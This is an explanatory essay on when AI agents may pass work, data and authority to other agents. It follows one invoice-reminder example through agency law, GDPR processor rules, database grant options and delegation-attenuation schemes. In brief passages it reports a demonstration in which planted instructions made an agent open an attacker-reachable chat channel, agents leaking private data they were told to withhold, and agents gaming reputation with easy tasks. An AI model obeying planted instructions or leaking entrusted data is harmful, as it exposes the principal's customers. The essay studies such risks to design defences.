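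But suppose A asks how to word a reminder to a bakery in Lyon that has owed €4,000 since March. A has not named the bakery, but someone in Lyon could perhaps guess which one it is. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which agents told to withhold private information routinely disclosed it while being helpful, for instance when justifying their actions. They add that leaks accumulate over many messages. One vague question may qualify for the exemption even though 40 such questions would amount to a list of debtors. A question can also delegate a task. To answer "Which of these customers is most likely to pay?", the recipient would have to do an analysis, and A would have to send it the accounts.

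**Sellers act for their own principals under their own authority.** If A buys €30 of postage from a shop's sales agent, the sales agent works for the shop. Whether A could spend the €30 depends on Mara's budget, not on whether A may redelegate.

Wang and colleagues distinguish delegation contracts, which set out what discretion an agent may exercise for its principal, from collaboration contracts, which set out what independently accountable parties owe one another. A supplier's promise to deliver doesn't authorise the customer's agent to exercise rights inside the supplier's organisation, and the customer's order doesn't make the supplier's agent a deputy of the customer. Reid and colleagues give the example of Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart. People still negotiate for the suppliers, but any agent a supplier sent would represent the supplier.

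C is the borderline case, because its operator sells translation. The operator acts for itself when it sets the price, but in translating the letters C does part of the job that Mara gave A, using information about her customers. A seller of postage, by contrast, supplies something of its own. The test should therefore apply to the translation even if B bought it in an ordinary purchase, since otherwise any agent could avoid the test by paying its helpers.

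### Copies of the same agent

The most contested case is an agent that starts copies of itself inside one organisation's system. For example, A has 40 invoice reminders to write, so it starts four copies on the company's own server and gives each ten invoices. The disagreement is over whether A has redelegated anything or is simply working on four things at once.

There is a decent case that the test does not apply. The copies run the same model from the same specification, under the same login, and no outsider sees the invoices. Mara selected A to do the work, and in a sense A is doing it. Researchers often treat such divisions of work as internal. Tomašev and colleagues describe hierarchical reinforcement learning, a training method in which a high-level controller sets goals for lower-level parts, as delegation within a single agent. They also write that systems based on language models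 can divide tasks internally or across distinct agents. Wang and colleagues class messages between agents within the tested system as internal behaviour, whereas the same message to an independent supplier's agent would cross the system's boundary.

Requiring a person to approve each worker would also be impractical, because coding agents start workers routinely and the person would soon stop reading the requests. Reid and colleagues list this decision fatigue among the causes of failed oversight.

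The case against the exemption is that each copy has A's specification but its own context. Reid and colleagues' way of counting therefore makes it a separate agent, and like B, it depends on what A passes on. If A pastes Mara's instruction unedited into all four copies, each will appear to have a budget of €200, and together they could spend €800. Any flaw in A's specification will also recur in every copy.

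Reid and colleagues extend authorisation to instances that an agent creates. They want each instance's authority correctly scoped, generally to a subset of its parent's permissions, and want organisations to govern the instance for as long as it exists. They also recommend identifiers that let investigators tell from the logs which of several otherwise identical instances did what.

Wang and colleagues' boundary gives the exemption less support than it appears to, because it determines which behaviour a tester scores as the system's, not whether one part had permission to appoint another. Wang and colleagues also hold that changing the software that fills a role does not automatically transfer authority or obligations.

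On balance, the test should apply to any copy that has its own context and receives part of the task. Most arguments for an exemption show that Mara probably wouldn't mind the copies, which is a reason to permit them rather than exempt them from the test. A broad default rule could permit thousands of copies without individual approval. If copies were exempt, A could ignore an instruction such as "never run more than one of these at a time" and the test would not detect the breach. The exemption still makes sense for parallel work in a single context, as when A asks its model for three versions of a sentence and picks one.

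"Inside one organisation" is also indefinite, because Reid and colleagues say an organisation can be any unit with governing authority, even a single team. If the marketing department runs the same product as A for its own use, that agent is a peer of A, not a copy.

### Silent grants and missing logs

Mara's instruction doesn't mention other agents, but the test still applies because A held her authority and gave part of the job to a distinct agent. The lack of a rule about redelegation affects only whether A had permission. Similarly, a tenant who rents her flat to someone else has sublet it, even if her lease doesn't mention subletting. A default rule may settle whether she had the right to. If neither the grant nor a default rule settles whether A had permission, the verdict is "undetermined".

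A missing log doesn't change what happened. Suppose reminders to the French customers go out at 13:40 in good French, although A has no translation tool, and the log has a gap from 13:10 onwards. If other records show that A sent the letters to another agent during the gap but don't show which one, nobody can tell whether Mara had approved the recipient. Reid and colleagues explain that the information needed to reconstruct a task may be scattered across several agents' contexts, with no single record of the whole. Gaps are therefore a normal risk in such systems and don't by themselves show that anybody did wrong.

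In Wang and colleagues' scheme, software never treats a check as passed when its result is unknown. If the missing information may still arrive, the software delays the action. If the problem requires a new decision about authority, the software refers it to an authorised person. Mara's company can do the same afterwards by searching for B's records or a translator's bill, and then asking whoever is responsible for the grant.

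Sometimes the gap in the logs is so large that nobody knows whether A handed anything over, so it is unclear whether the test applies. If A could have reached another agent at the time, it is safer to record the run as "undetermined", because a company could otherwise improve its record by deleting its logs.

### False exemptions

The tool exemption is easy to claim by mistake. A's list of tools might include "translate letter", which takes in text and returns text. That tool could be an agent that plans its work, looks up legal terms on the web and sends difficult passages to yet another agent. A would notice no difference from a simple translation model. Mara's company would have to ask the supplier whether the software chooses its own steps and whether it can pass work to other services. If so, the exemption does not apply, although A's operator may have a good excuse for not knowing.

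A party assumed to be human can turn out to be an agent. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may misjudge systems built for human customers or suppliers. If a customer uses an AI browser or a supplier uses an agent, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control. The company can't easily detect such agents. Even if it provides separate interfaces for people and agents, an undeclared agent could use the one for people, and capable agents increasingly defeat the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to stop them.

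If A emails ten letters to Jonas, a freelance translator, and he translates them himself, A has given work to a person. The test covers only work given to AI agents, so it does not apply, though Mara might object just as strongly. If an agent answers Jonas's email and does the translation, A has given work to an agent and the test applies. The test does not apply to every hidden agent, however. A customer's agent that reads a payment reminder, for example, acts for the customer and has received no part of A's job.

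One can also count too many agents. A may run on the model supplier's servers. Reid and colleagues regard the supplier and the organisation using the agent as jointly deploying one agent, so Mara's company doesn't redelegate anything merely by using a hosted product.

### When to revisit a verdict

An exemption depends on facts that can change during a run. An agent that cannot reach any other agent at the start might be able to reach one later, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, some agents can acquire new channels or connect to outside services while they are working. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, planted instructions made an agent create a new chat connection. A bot built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, then accepted messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

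Mara's company should revisit the verdict if A gains a new tool or connection, a supplier replaces a simple program with an agent, or a recipient that used to answer questions starts doing work. The same applies if lost records turn up or someone thought to have done the job personally discloses that an agent did it.

If the translation tool became an agent in June, the runs in May keep their exemption, because a change in the facts affects only later runs. A discovery that the tool had been an agent all along would overturn the May verdicts too. Wang and colleagues add late evidence to the record as a new entry and leave the earlier history intact. This works well for verdicts, because an auditor can then see both the original exemption and the reason for withdrawing it.

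### Choosing a denominator

The distinction between verdicts matters most when somebody reports a rate. In a hypothetical example, Mara's company reviews 200 runs of agent A, each with at most one handoff. The test did not apply to 120 runs because they had no handoff. The remaining 80 runs had one handoff each, of which 50 were authorised, 10 were unauthorised and 20 were undetermined.

| Calculation | Rate | Meaning |
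|---|---|---|
| 10/200 | 5% | Share of all runs with a known unauthorised handoff |
| 10/80 | 12.5% | Share of runs with a handoff in which the handoff was known to be unauthorised |
| 10/60 | 16.7% | Share of handoffs with a settled verdict that were unauthorised |

The 5% figure helps somebody planning A's workload estimate how many runs will end in a known breach, but it is a poor measure of how A behaves when it hands work on. If the company adds 200 simple jobs that involve no handoff, the rate halves to 2.5% although A's behaviour hasn't changed. Comparisons between agents can mislead for the same reason. An agent that makes only 20 handoffs in 200 runs, 10 of them unauthorised, also scores 5%, but half of its handoffs are breaches.

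The 12.5% figure describes handoffs better, but it is a minimum because it counts all 20 undetermined handoffs as authorised. If all 20 were unauthorised, the true rate would be 30/80, or 37.5%.

The 16.7% figure leaves out the 20 undetermined handoffs. It is a good estimate for all 80 only if the undetermined handoffs had a similar breach rate to the others. They may not have, because an agent that uses unapproved services may also act where the company's logs don't record it. The company would do best to report 10 known breaches in 80 handoffs, with 20 undetermined and a possible breach rate of 12.5% to 37.5%.

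How the dispute about copies is settled can also change these figures. Suppose 30 of the 50 authorised handoffs were to copies of A. If the company declared copies exempt, 50 of the 80 handoffs would remain, and the rate of known breaches would rise from 12.5% to 20%. Anyone publishing a rate therefore needs to list the exemptions with it.

### Decision table

The questions are answered in order, and the first "no" determines the verdict. If the answer to any question is "unknown", the verdict is "undetermined" unless a later answer establishes a clear exemption.

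| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Had somebody delegated authority to the first agent, even if that authority has since expired? | Not applicable | Continue |
| Could the agent reach or start another agent, including through shared files? | Not applicable | Continue |
| Did it hand something to a recipient during this run? | Not applicable | Continue |
| Is the recipient an AI agent with its own context, whatever its label? A copy counts. | Not applicable | Continue |
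| Did the recipient get a task, authority or restricted data, and not merely a question? | Not applicable | Continue |
| Did the recipient do part of the principal's job, and not merely sell something of its own? | Not applicable | Continue |
| Did the first agent bring the recipient in, without the principal having appointed it directly? | Not applicable | Continue |
| Did a grant, default rule or approval in force at the time permit this handoff? | Unauthorised | Authorised |

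## What holds when the grant is silent about passing work on

Mara told agent A what to do with 40 invoices and did not mention other agents. Few people think to mention them when they give software a job, so whether a handoff is allowed usually depends on a default rule, which applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Lawyers have written default rules for deputies and data processors, and engineers have written them for computer accounts. These rules conflict, so A's handoff to agent B can be a breach under one and proper under another.

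### The maxim and its exceptions

Agency law starts from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate", because a principal picks an agent for that agent's skill or honesty and has formed no opinion of the people the agent might pick. Courts have not applied the maxim to every small act. In *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857), an Illinois case, the court said it applies only where a substitute might neglect or injure the principal's interest. The court reasoned that many acts are "of an indifferent nature" and that an agent might find it very inconvenient to do them all in person.

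Section 2349 of the California Civil Code turns the maxim and its exceptions into a closed list. Unless the principal has specially forbidden it, an agent can delegate:

- a purely mechanical act
- an act that the agent cannot perform and the sub-agent lawfully can
- powers that people in that place usually delegate
- powers that the principal has specially authorised the agent to delegate

Suppose A were a human assistant in California. B's drafting probably involves both mechanical work, such as putting names and amounts into a fixed letter, and judgement, such as deciding how firmly to address a customer of twenty years. The exception for acts beyond the agent's ability doesn't cover the drafting, because A can draft, but it might cover the translation if A knew no French. Custom offers little support for delegating either, since Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination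 between agents was rare outside coding. That could change within a year or two, and the same instruction, with no mention of delegation, would then authorise more than it does now.

Consent to delegation can be implicit. In *Planters' & Farmers' National Bank v. First National Bank* (1876), a North Carolina case, a bank agreed to collect a draft without charge. It sent the draft to another bank, which collected the money and failed before handing it over. Judge Bynum wrote that the claim against the first bank depended on whether that bank had the right to delegate, and that a principal can confer this right expressly or otherwise.

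According to *Liability and Delegation*, legalguide.ie's guide to Irish law, the law readily implies a right to delegate when, for instance, the acts are routine and need no special skill or personal confidence. A principal who has put up with delegation may also lose the right to object, at least until they give reasonable notice. If Mara has watched A use B every month since spring without objecting, she probably can't call this month's handoff a breach.

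Section 190 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872 gives the agent more freedom to delegate. It bars delegation only of acts that the agent has expressly or impliedly undertaken to perform personally, with exceptions for trade custom and for work that by its nature requires a sub-agent. Under this rule, someone would first have to show that A had undertaken to do the drafting itself.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) does not list which acts can be delegated. It requires only that the agent have actual or apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to act if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it to do so. The Restatements are secondary sources, so they guide courts but do not have the force of a statute (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

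Mara allowed €200 for "services", so a reasonable assistant could infer that she expected to pay somebody, plausibly a translator. This makes paid translation by C easier to justify than free drafting by B. But B chose C, although Mara gave the budget to A.

### Who answers for the helper

A bookkeeping firm is a simpler example than a program because it can be an agent in law. Suppose Mara's company hires such a firm to send the reminders, and the firm, with authority to do so, engages a freelance translator as a subagent. Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, the translator is an agent of both the firm and Mara's company, and the firm is responsible to Mara's company for the translator's conduct. If the translator writes a €400 debt as €4,000, Mara's company can hold the firm responsible.

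If Mara's company hires the translator directly, the translator and the firm are coagents, meaning agents with the same principal. The firm doesn't answer for the translator's mistakes merely because the two work together. An agent can also hire a coagent in the principal's name. For example, when an office manager hires a clerk in the company's name, the clerk becomes the company's agent, and the manager does not personally guarantee the clerk's work.

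If the firm had no authority to appoint anyone, it could still pay somebody to help, but at its own risk. Under section 2350 of the California Civil Code, the helper would be the firm's agent and would have "no connection" with Mara's company. This fits a court's statement quoted by TheNigeriaLawyer, a legal news site, that the maxim prevents an agent from making a third person the agent of the principal. "No connection" describes only the legal relationship, and the helper would still have the debtors' names.

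Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the first agent does, and the first agent isn't responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts. The bookkeeping firm could therefore defeat a customer's claim about the mistranslated debt and still be liable to Mara's company for the mistranslation.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility in a chain of AI agents should follow the contracts between adjacent agents. If B passes A's task to C and C's work causes A a loss, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C. An appointing agent has a similar responsibility under the Restatement. But a legal subagent also owes duties to the original principal, whereas in this scheme A has no contract with C. The difference would matter if the company running B went bankrupt, because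 A might then be unable to recover its loss from either B or C.

### Substitution in civil law

In civil-law countries, including most of continental Europe, the nearest equivalent of an agency agreement is the contract of mandate, and the person who acts is the mandatary. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system of digitally signed permissions for AI agents modelled on the Italian version of this contract. The paper invokes *sostituzione del mandatario*, the substitution of a mandatary, for its chains of permissions.

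Article 1717 of the Italian Civil Code deals mainly with who is responsible when a mandatary appoints a substitute. A mandatary who does so without authorisation, when the nature of the task did not require it, is responsible for what the substitute does. If the principal authorised a substitute without naming one, the mandatary is responsible only for a careless choice. The principal can also take action directly against the substitute, whereas under California's section 2350 the two would have no connection.

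Philippine law, also in the civil-law tradition, goes further. The Philippine firm Alburo Law Offices describes a presumption that an agent has the power to appoint a substitute, who then becomes the principal's agent. If Mara and A were people subject to Philippine law, her silence would count as permission.

Racioppi's software is stricter than Article 1717, the Italian rule it invokes. Each signed mandate has a field for whether the agent may issue sub-mandates, and the system denies any tool call that no valid chain of mandates covers. If B has no sub-mandate, it can't send a letter, whereas under Article 1717 B could send it and the mandatary would be responsible. Racioppi describes the system as under construction and reports no empirical results.

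### Whether these rules reach software

Legislators and courts wrote these rules for people and organisations, and whether they can apply to a program is disputed. Kleinberger (2011), a US textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and Lee and Lee observe that an AI agent has no legal personality and isn't a party to the contract under which it handles data. On this view, if Mara's company runs A and B on its own server, the company has used two programs and nobody has appointed a subagent. The law of agency becomes relevant only when another company, such as C's operator, gets involved.

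Racioppi argues that a principal who signs a machine-readable mandate performs a legal act of delegation, but concedes that this is an "alignment claim, not settled doctrine". *Overlaying Governance* treats delegation as a transfer of duties, an idea it takes from contract law. The choice of analogy affects the default when a grant is silent, because US contract law generally lets a party have someone else perform its duties unless the other side has a substantial interest in that party's own performance.

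*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the reasons behind agency law can still apply to A. It makes sense to ask of software, too, whether the principal cares who does the work and whether the work needs judgement. Calling a handoff "unauthorised" by this analogy describes the handoff but doesn't establish that anybody is liable.

### Written permission under the GDPR

Data-protection law binds the companies that run agents, so it applies whether or not a program can legally be an agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a controller, and one that handles the data on the controller's behalf a processor. Mara's company is the controller of its customers' data.

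Article 28(2) forbids a processor from engaging another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation. The authorisation can be specific, naming one translation company, or general, allowing the processor to choose. Under a general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about any intended addition or replacement so that the controller can object. If the controller has said nothing, the processor may not engage another processor.

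Article 28(4) requires the first processor to bind the new one to the same data-protection obligations as its own. If the new processor fails to meet them, the first remains fully liable to the controller. The first processor's position is close to that of an agent who appoints a subagent, except that the new processor's duties must be set out in a binding contract or similar legal instrument.

If a software vendor runs A and B as a hosted service for Mara's company, the vendor is a processor. It may not send letters containing personal data to C's operator unless the company has authorised this in writing. Even a general authorisation works poorly with agents that choose their helpers as they go. If B finds a translation service at 13:40 and sends it the letters at 13:41, Mara's company has no real chance to object.

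If Mara's company runs A and B itself, the handoff between them involves no other processor, and Article 28 does not apply to it. When C's operator translates the letters on the company's behalf, it becomes the company's own processor, and Article 28(3) requires a contract between the two. A letter that names a sole trader or a contact person contains personal data, though one addressed only to a limited company's accounts department might not.

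### Databases and capabilities

SQL, the standard language for databases, separates the right to use something from the right to pass it on. In PostgreSQL, a user who receives a privilege can grant it to others only if the *GRANT* command that gave it included the words "with grant option". A user who tries to pass on several privileges but holds the grant option for only some of them passes on only those.

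Actian's *The Grant Option*, a manual page for another database, has an example with three users. Tony lets Laura read his table and adds the grant option, so Laura can let Evan read it too. She doesn't give Evan the option, so he can't let anyone else read it. A is in Evan's position from the start, because Mara didn't mention passing access on. But the rule covers only database privileges. A can read the invoices and paste them into a message to B without granting B any privilege.

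Capability systems have the opposite default. Whoever holds the token that carries a right can usually pass on all or part of that right. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this makes delegation safer than under access lists, which record what each user may do. Access lists cannot give a new process only the privileges it needs. A capability system would let A start B with read access to one invoice instead of everything A's login allows.

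The spread of access can be controlled even when holders are free to pass it on. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that an access-control system should distribute the rights people need to cooperate and limit the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities. They dispute supposed proofs that capability systems cannot enforce revocation, because those proofs considered only how access rights were arranged. For instance, a programmer can give A access to the invoices through an intermediary program that shuts off at 17:00. A would then lose access, as would anyone A had passed it to.

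Designs for AI agents also differ on this default. *Overlaying Governance* lets an agent delegate onward unless somebody has set a depth limit, but it restricts what the next agent can reach. For example, the next agent, B, could open a folder of invoices only if a chain of delegation led back to a person who may open it and B had an active session in the part of the company the folder belongs to.

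Lee and Lee propose a restrictive default for dataspaces, where companies write their data contracts in a language called ODRL. They found that ODRL has no term that restricts redelegation to a sub-agent. Under their default, the ceiling from their certificate-of-origin example would apply if the owner set no other terms, and the owner could relax it in any particular agreement.

### How the verdicts differ for Mara

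SQL and capability systems determine what software permits, which can differ from what a principal has authorised. A company could still adopt either system's default as its rule for agents. The table is written as though a company had done so and as though agency law applied to programs.

| Default | A hands the drafting to B, inside the company | B hands the translation to C, run by another company |
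|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code | Unauthorised, unless the drafting is purely mechanical | Unauthorised if B had no valid authority; otherwise allowed only within the list |
| Restatement | Depends on what Mara's words and past conduct reasonably convey | The same, with the budget for services as some evidence of consent |
| Philippine presumption | Authorised | Authorised, if the presumption extends to substitutes |
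| GDPR, Article 28 | Not covered if the company runs both agents | Unauthorised without the required written terms, if the letters contain personal data |
| SQL without the grant option | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| Capability systems | Authorised | Authorised |

Nothing in the table binds two programs that Mara's company runs on its own server. If the company has no policy or established practice for such handoffs, A's handoff to B is "undetermined". The handoff to C is easier to judge because data-protection law binds the companies involved. If the letters name people and nobody has a contract with C's operator, that handoff is unauthorised, whatever A and B believed about Mara's wishes.

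Section 2368 of the California Civil Code makes a related distinction for factors, who are agents that sell goods entrusted to them. A factor may delegate to a partner or servant but not to someone in independent employment. A helper that A starts on the company's server is like a servant, while C's operator is an independent business.

### The case for letting agents pass work on

Agents normally divide up tasks, and an agent that had to stop for approval each time would be much less useful. If A gave each of the 40 letters to a drafting helper and each helper then needed a translator, Mara would have to approve 80 handoffs. At one minute each, that would take her an hour and twenty minutes, which is probably enough time to write the reminders herself.

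Human approval brings the decision fatigue that Reid and colleagues describe, and approvers must also be paid. In Lee and Lee's system, agents draft changes to data-sharing policies and people review them. A central pool would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. Handoffs between agents are presumably far more frequent than policy changes, so approving every handoff would cost more.

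*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison and colleagues, 1999) gives an older argument, based on digital certificates that carry permissions. Its example is a firewall protecting US military computers. A central list of everyone allowed through would be huge and would require further lists of who could edit it. With certificates, the firewall needs a single entry, for the Secretary of Defense, who authorises subordinates, who authorise theirs. Each decision is made by someone who knows the people concerned. The chain ends with an enlisted man who can use one protocol and cannot delegate further.

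Ellison and colleagues also report that some in the group that designed the certificates objected that a ban on delegation leads to shared credentials, as Bucci now argues about agents. The holder of a permission could lend out the private key, or set up a service that signs requests for others. The group replied that people value their keys too much to lend them, or may keep them in hardware that prevents copying. An AI agent has no personal stake in its key, so the first reason is weak for software. The second still applies if the company's system holds the key and A can only ask the system to use it.

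### The case for requiring permission

The principal chose this agent and may need to know who else is acting. Ellison and colleagues give the example of the US Commerce Department, which might authorise manufacturers to declare encryption software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let one authorise another. The group settled on a yes-or-no delegation field for its certificates partly because of cases like this. It rejected a numerical limit on delegation depth, largely because nobody could predict the right depth.

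Mara's company may have similar reasons to keep track of the chain. Passing responsibility from one link to the next works only if each link has a contract backed by a solvent party. B is a program, and if it accepted C's standard terms with a click, Mara's company might learn what it had agreed to only after something went wrong.

A's vendor is also better informed than Mara. The vendor knows whether A tends to engage helpers, while Mara may not know that A can. A restrictive default gives the vendor a reason to tell her and ask for permission, whereas a permissive one lets the vendor say nothing. Contract theorists call this kind of rule a penalty default because it disadvantages the better-informed party until that party discloses what it knows.

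Mistakes under the two defaults also differ in severity. If A wrongly refrains from using C, some reminders go out late or in the wrong language. If B wrongly uses C, the debtors' names end up on another company's machines, and nobody can be sure of getting them back. This is a good argument for restriction where a handoff crosses a company boundary, but a much weaker one for a helper that runs for ten minutes on the company's own server and sees only what A could see.

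### Standing permission for reversible work

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a middle position. Agents would have standing permission for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, based on facts such as membership of the organisation or a safety certificate. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. They class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible. A could therefore have B draft the letters without asking permission, but having B send them would call for stricter control.

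A simple version of this rule fails for C. Translating a letter looks reversible, since anyone can throw away a bad translation, but B can't undo disclosing the letter to C's operator. The company therefore has to judge the handoff as well as the work. Tomašev and colleagues treat the sensitivity of the information a task requires as a separate characteristic, and they say that standing permissions suit standard data and generic tools. A list of debtors is not standard data, so on a full reading of their proposal B should ask before it uses C.

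Small permissions can also add up. If C charges €5 a letter, each payment is trivial, but 40 of them use up Mara's €200. Racioppi's mandates can include a limit on cumulative spending, which would cover this case when one agent makes all the payments. Racioppi lists how such limits should work when an agent delegates as one of several open design questions.

Somebody also has to decide which handoffs need approval. If A decides, a planted instruction or a misjudgement could lead it to misclassify the handoff to C. Permission could depend on an agent's reputation, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Software can more easily check whether a helper runs on the company's own systems, and for Mara's company that test correctly separates B from C.

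Racioppi's design shows how the rule could work. Each permission to use a tool is set so that a call goes ahead, waits for a person to confirm it, or fails. An agent that passes the permission on can't weaken the setting, so if A needs confirmation before sending anything outside the company, B does too. The person who confirms sees the relevant clause of the mandate next to the proposed action. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to answer and how often they give up, which will matter because a confirmation step that everyone clicks through offers little protection.

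With a rule like this, Mara would get one request instead of 80. B's drafting would go ahead, and she would decide once whether this translation company may see the letters. If she is in a meeting until 17:00 and doesn't answer, A should not treat her silence as approval. A can send the letters that need no translation and leave the rest for the next day, when it will need a new grant from her.

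## What a grant of redelegation authority has to specify

Default rules only fill gaps, so a principal who doesn't want to depend on them has to write down what the agent may pass on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls delegation implicit when a system infers authority from an instruction or session context, and explicit when it produces a concrete record such as a credential or policy decision. Whatever Mara's original instruction conveyed about B and C was implicit.

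An explicit grant needs to specify nine terms: whether A may redelegate, to whom, for which operations and data, for what purpose, to what depth, until when, with whose approval, what must be reported, and what the recipient may pass on in turn. This list is a synthesis, and DelegateGuard, Racioppi's Mandato and Lee and Lee's ceiling each omit some of its terms.

### Whether the agent may redelegate, and to whom

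If the grant doesn't specify whether A may bring in anyone else, a default rule applies. A single yes or no for the whole job is usually too broad. Mara may be happy for A to hand over the drafting but want A itself to decide which customers to chase, so the grant should specify which parts of the task A may redelegate.

If the grant doesn't limit recipients, A may choose any agent it can reach. The grant can name particular agents or describe a class, such as agents on the company's own servers. Names are exact but go out of date. Mandato identifies an agent by its cryptographic key, a fingerprint of its deployment and its model version, so a permission for B might no longer match B after an update. A class still applies after an update, but somebody has to decide which agents belong to it. *AESP* (2026), an economic protocol for AI agents, has the person at the top of the chain sign a certificate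 and a policy for each new sub-agent. This is reasonable when A needs one translation company, but tedious when it needs forty drafting helpers.

### Operations and data

A recipient with no limit on its operations can do whatever its login permits. Tomašev and colleagues want grants to specify the operations an agent may carry out, such as read-only access to particular rows, and not just the tool or dataset. Each permission in Mandato names a tool and sets conditions on the call. A condition can require a fixed value, a value from a list, a number within a range or text that starts with given characters. Mara could permit the mail tool only for the 40 customers' addresses. Racioppi keeps the language for writing conditions small so that a person can explain each condition in a decision in one line.

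Grants usually refer to data by label, so whoever assigns the labels can change what a grant permits. In Lee and Lee's certificate of origin, the consignee (the party receiving the goods) belongs to the most protected class. If somebody relabels the consignee as a public fact, sub-agents can read it and the duty to anonymise it lapses, although nobody has changed the policy's wording. A reviewer would probably take the change for a label correction. Lee and Lee therefore treat relabelling as a policy change and require two people to approve it.

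A grant also has to deal with material that didn't exist when the principal wrote the grant, such as A's notes on each customer. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, lets a parent share code branches it created during the job. A child can therefore have access to branches that no grant higher up the chain lists. The system limits each descendant to the grant at the top of the chain plus the branches and messages of the agents in between.

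### Purpose, depth and expiry

If the grant doesn't state a purpose, B can use the names and amounts for another job without exceeding any limit on data. If it doesn't state a depth, the chain can keep growing after Mara has stopped paying attention. *Overlaying Governance* calls delegation with a depth limit "depth-bounded" and writes the limit as *K*. With *K* = 0 the holder may not delegate onward, and with *K* = 1 the holder may delegate one step further. *AESP* has a default maximum of five, which users can change.

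Setting the depth too low often does little harm. If B is not allowed to engage C, B can return the drafts to A, and A can engage C itself.

Without an expiry time, B's authority lasts until somebody remembers to revoke it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a child's authority to end no later than its parent's. DelegateGuard can revoke grants but doesn't set expiry times, though Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a company could add them. *Overlaying Governance* treats a time limit as one kind of condition. Mara could end the grant at 17:00 or when the fortieth reminder goes out, whichever comes first.

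B may also hold authority from someone else. VERA, one of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, preserves access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. Under that rule, B could keep working for the marketing department after Mara's job ends.

### Approval and reporting

If the grant has no term on approval, Mara can only permit a kind of handoff in advance or forbid it. Under Racioppi's rule, a confirmation requirement can't weaken as authority passes down the chain. So if A needs Mara's confirmation to email an outsider, it can't avoid that requirement by starting B with permission to email without asking.

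*AESP* sends every request for review to the person at the top, along with the list of agents in between. A parent agent can't approve its own sub-agent's request. *Overlaying Governance* also describes group delegation, which is valid only if several principals authorise it, for example two managers out of three. That might suit the release of a customer list to another company, but would be excessive for a drafting helper.

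If A doesn't have to report a handoff, Mara may never learn that C has the letters, and then she couldn't object or ask C's operator to delete them. With the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues propose, A can check both B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. These reports arrive after C has seen the letters, so the grant should also require notice before anything leaves the company.

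### How much smaller a child grant must be

Tran-Truong and colleagues turn several of these terms into a rule that a program can check. DelegateGuard represents a grant as *G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩, where:

- *h* is the holder, the agent that may use the grant
- *p* is the purpose
- *L* is the set of labels for the data that the holder may handle
- *O* is the set of permitted operations, such as reading or transmitting
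- *S* is the set of sinks, the destinations to which data may go
- *d* is the remaining delegation depth, a whole number from zero upwards
- *r* records whether somebody has revoked the grant

Let *G*ₚ be the parent's grant and *G*꜀ the child grant that the parent wants to create. The program accepts *G*꜀ only if all five of these conditions hold:

- purpose(*G*꜀) ⪯ purpose(*G*ₚ)
- labels(*G*꜀) ⊆ labels(*G*ₚ)
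- operations(*G*꜀) ⊆ operations(*G*ₚ)
- sinks(*G*꜀) ⊆ sinks(*G*ₚ)
- depth(*G*꜀) < depth(*G*ₚ)

The sign ⪯ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or falls within it. The sign ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's, and the two sets may be equal. The sign < means that the child's value is lower than the parent's. The parent's grant must also be active and have a depth above zero.

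A could therefore give B its own purpose, data, operations and destinations unchanged, but if A's depth is 2, B's must be 1 or 0. Because depth falls at every handoff, a child grant is always smaller than its parent, and a chain that starts at depth 2 ends after at most two handoffs.

In Tran-Truong and colleagues' contract example, if the agent that summarises the contract tried to add an outside web address to the formatting worker's destinations, the program would reject that grant before the worker did anything.

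Racioppi's rule covers time and approval, which DelegateGuard's omits. A sub-mandate from A to B is valid only if its permissions are a subset of A's (Σ′ ⊆ Σ), its period of validity falls within A's (*V*′ ⊆ *V*), it keeps every condition on use that A was under (Γ′ ⊇ Γ), and it weakens no confirmation requirement. A may add conditions, because more conditions mean less authority.

Read literally, Σ′ ⊆ Σ would let A drop a permission but not tighten one, for example by cutting a payment limit from €200 to €50. Racioppi presumably means that B may make only calls that A could make, and leaves a formal treatment for future work.

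Systems also differ in how they handle a request that is too broad. *L3M* refuses the whole request, whereas PostgreSQL grants whatever part the user is allowed to grant. Refusal seems better for agents. If the software quietly trimmed B's grant, B might start a job it couldn't finish, and A might not notice that it had asked for too much.

Any such rule needs a way to tell which of two scopes is smaller, and *Overlaying Governance* observes that this differs from one domain to another. Permission to read an invoice is clearly smaller than permission to read and edit it. But access to every field of one invoice is neither smaller nor larger than access to the due dates of all 40, so an agent that holds one can't exchange it for the other.

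The comparison with the parent also doesn't detect a first grant that is too broad. DelegateGuard enforces such a grant as written. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may select the initial scope, and attenuation doesn't correct a bad selection.

### What an agent may grant, as distinct from what it may do

DelegateGuard compares the child's grant with everything the parent may do. The meta-permissions in Tomašev and colleagues' paper add a separate limit on what the parent may grant. Mara could let A read, draft, send and pay, but let it pass on only the permissions to read and draft. A could then send reminders itself but couldn't authorise B to send them.

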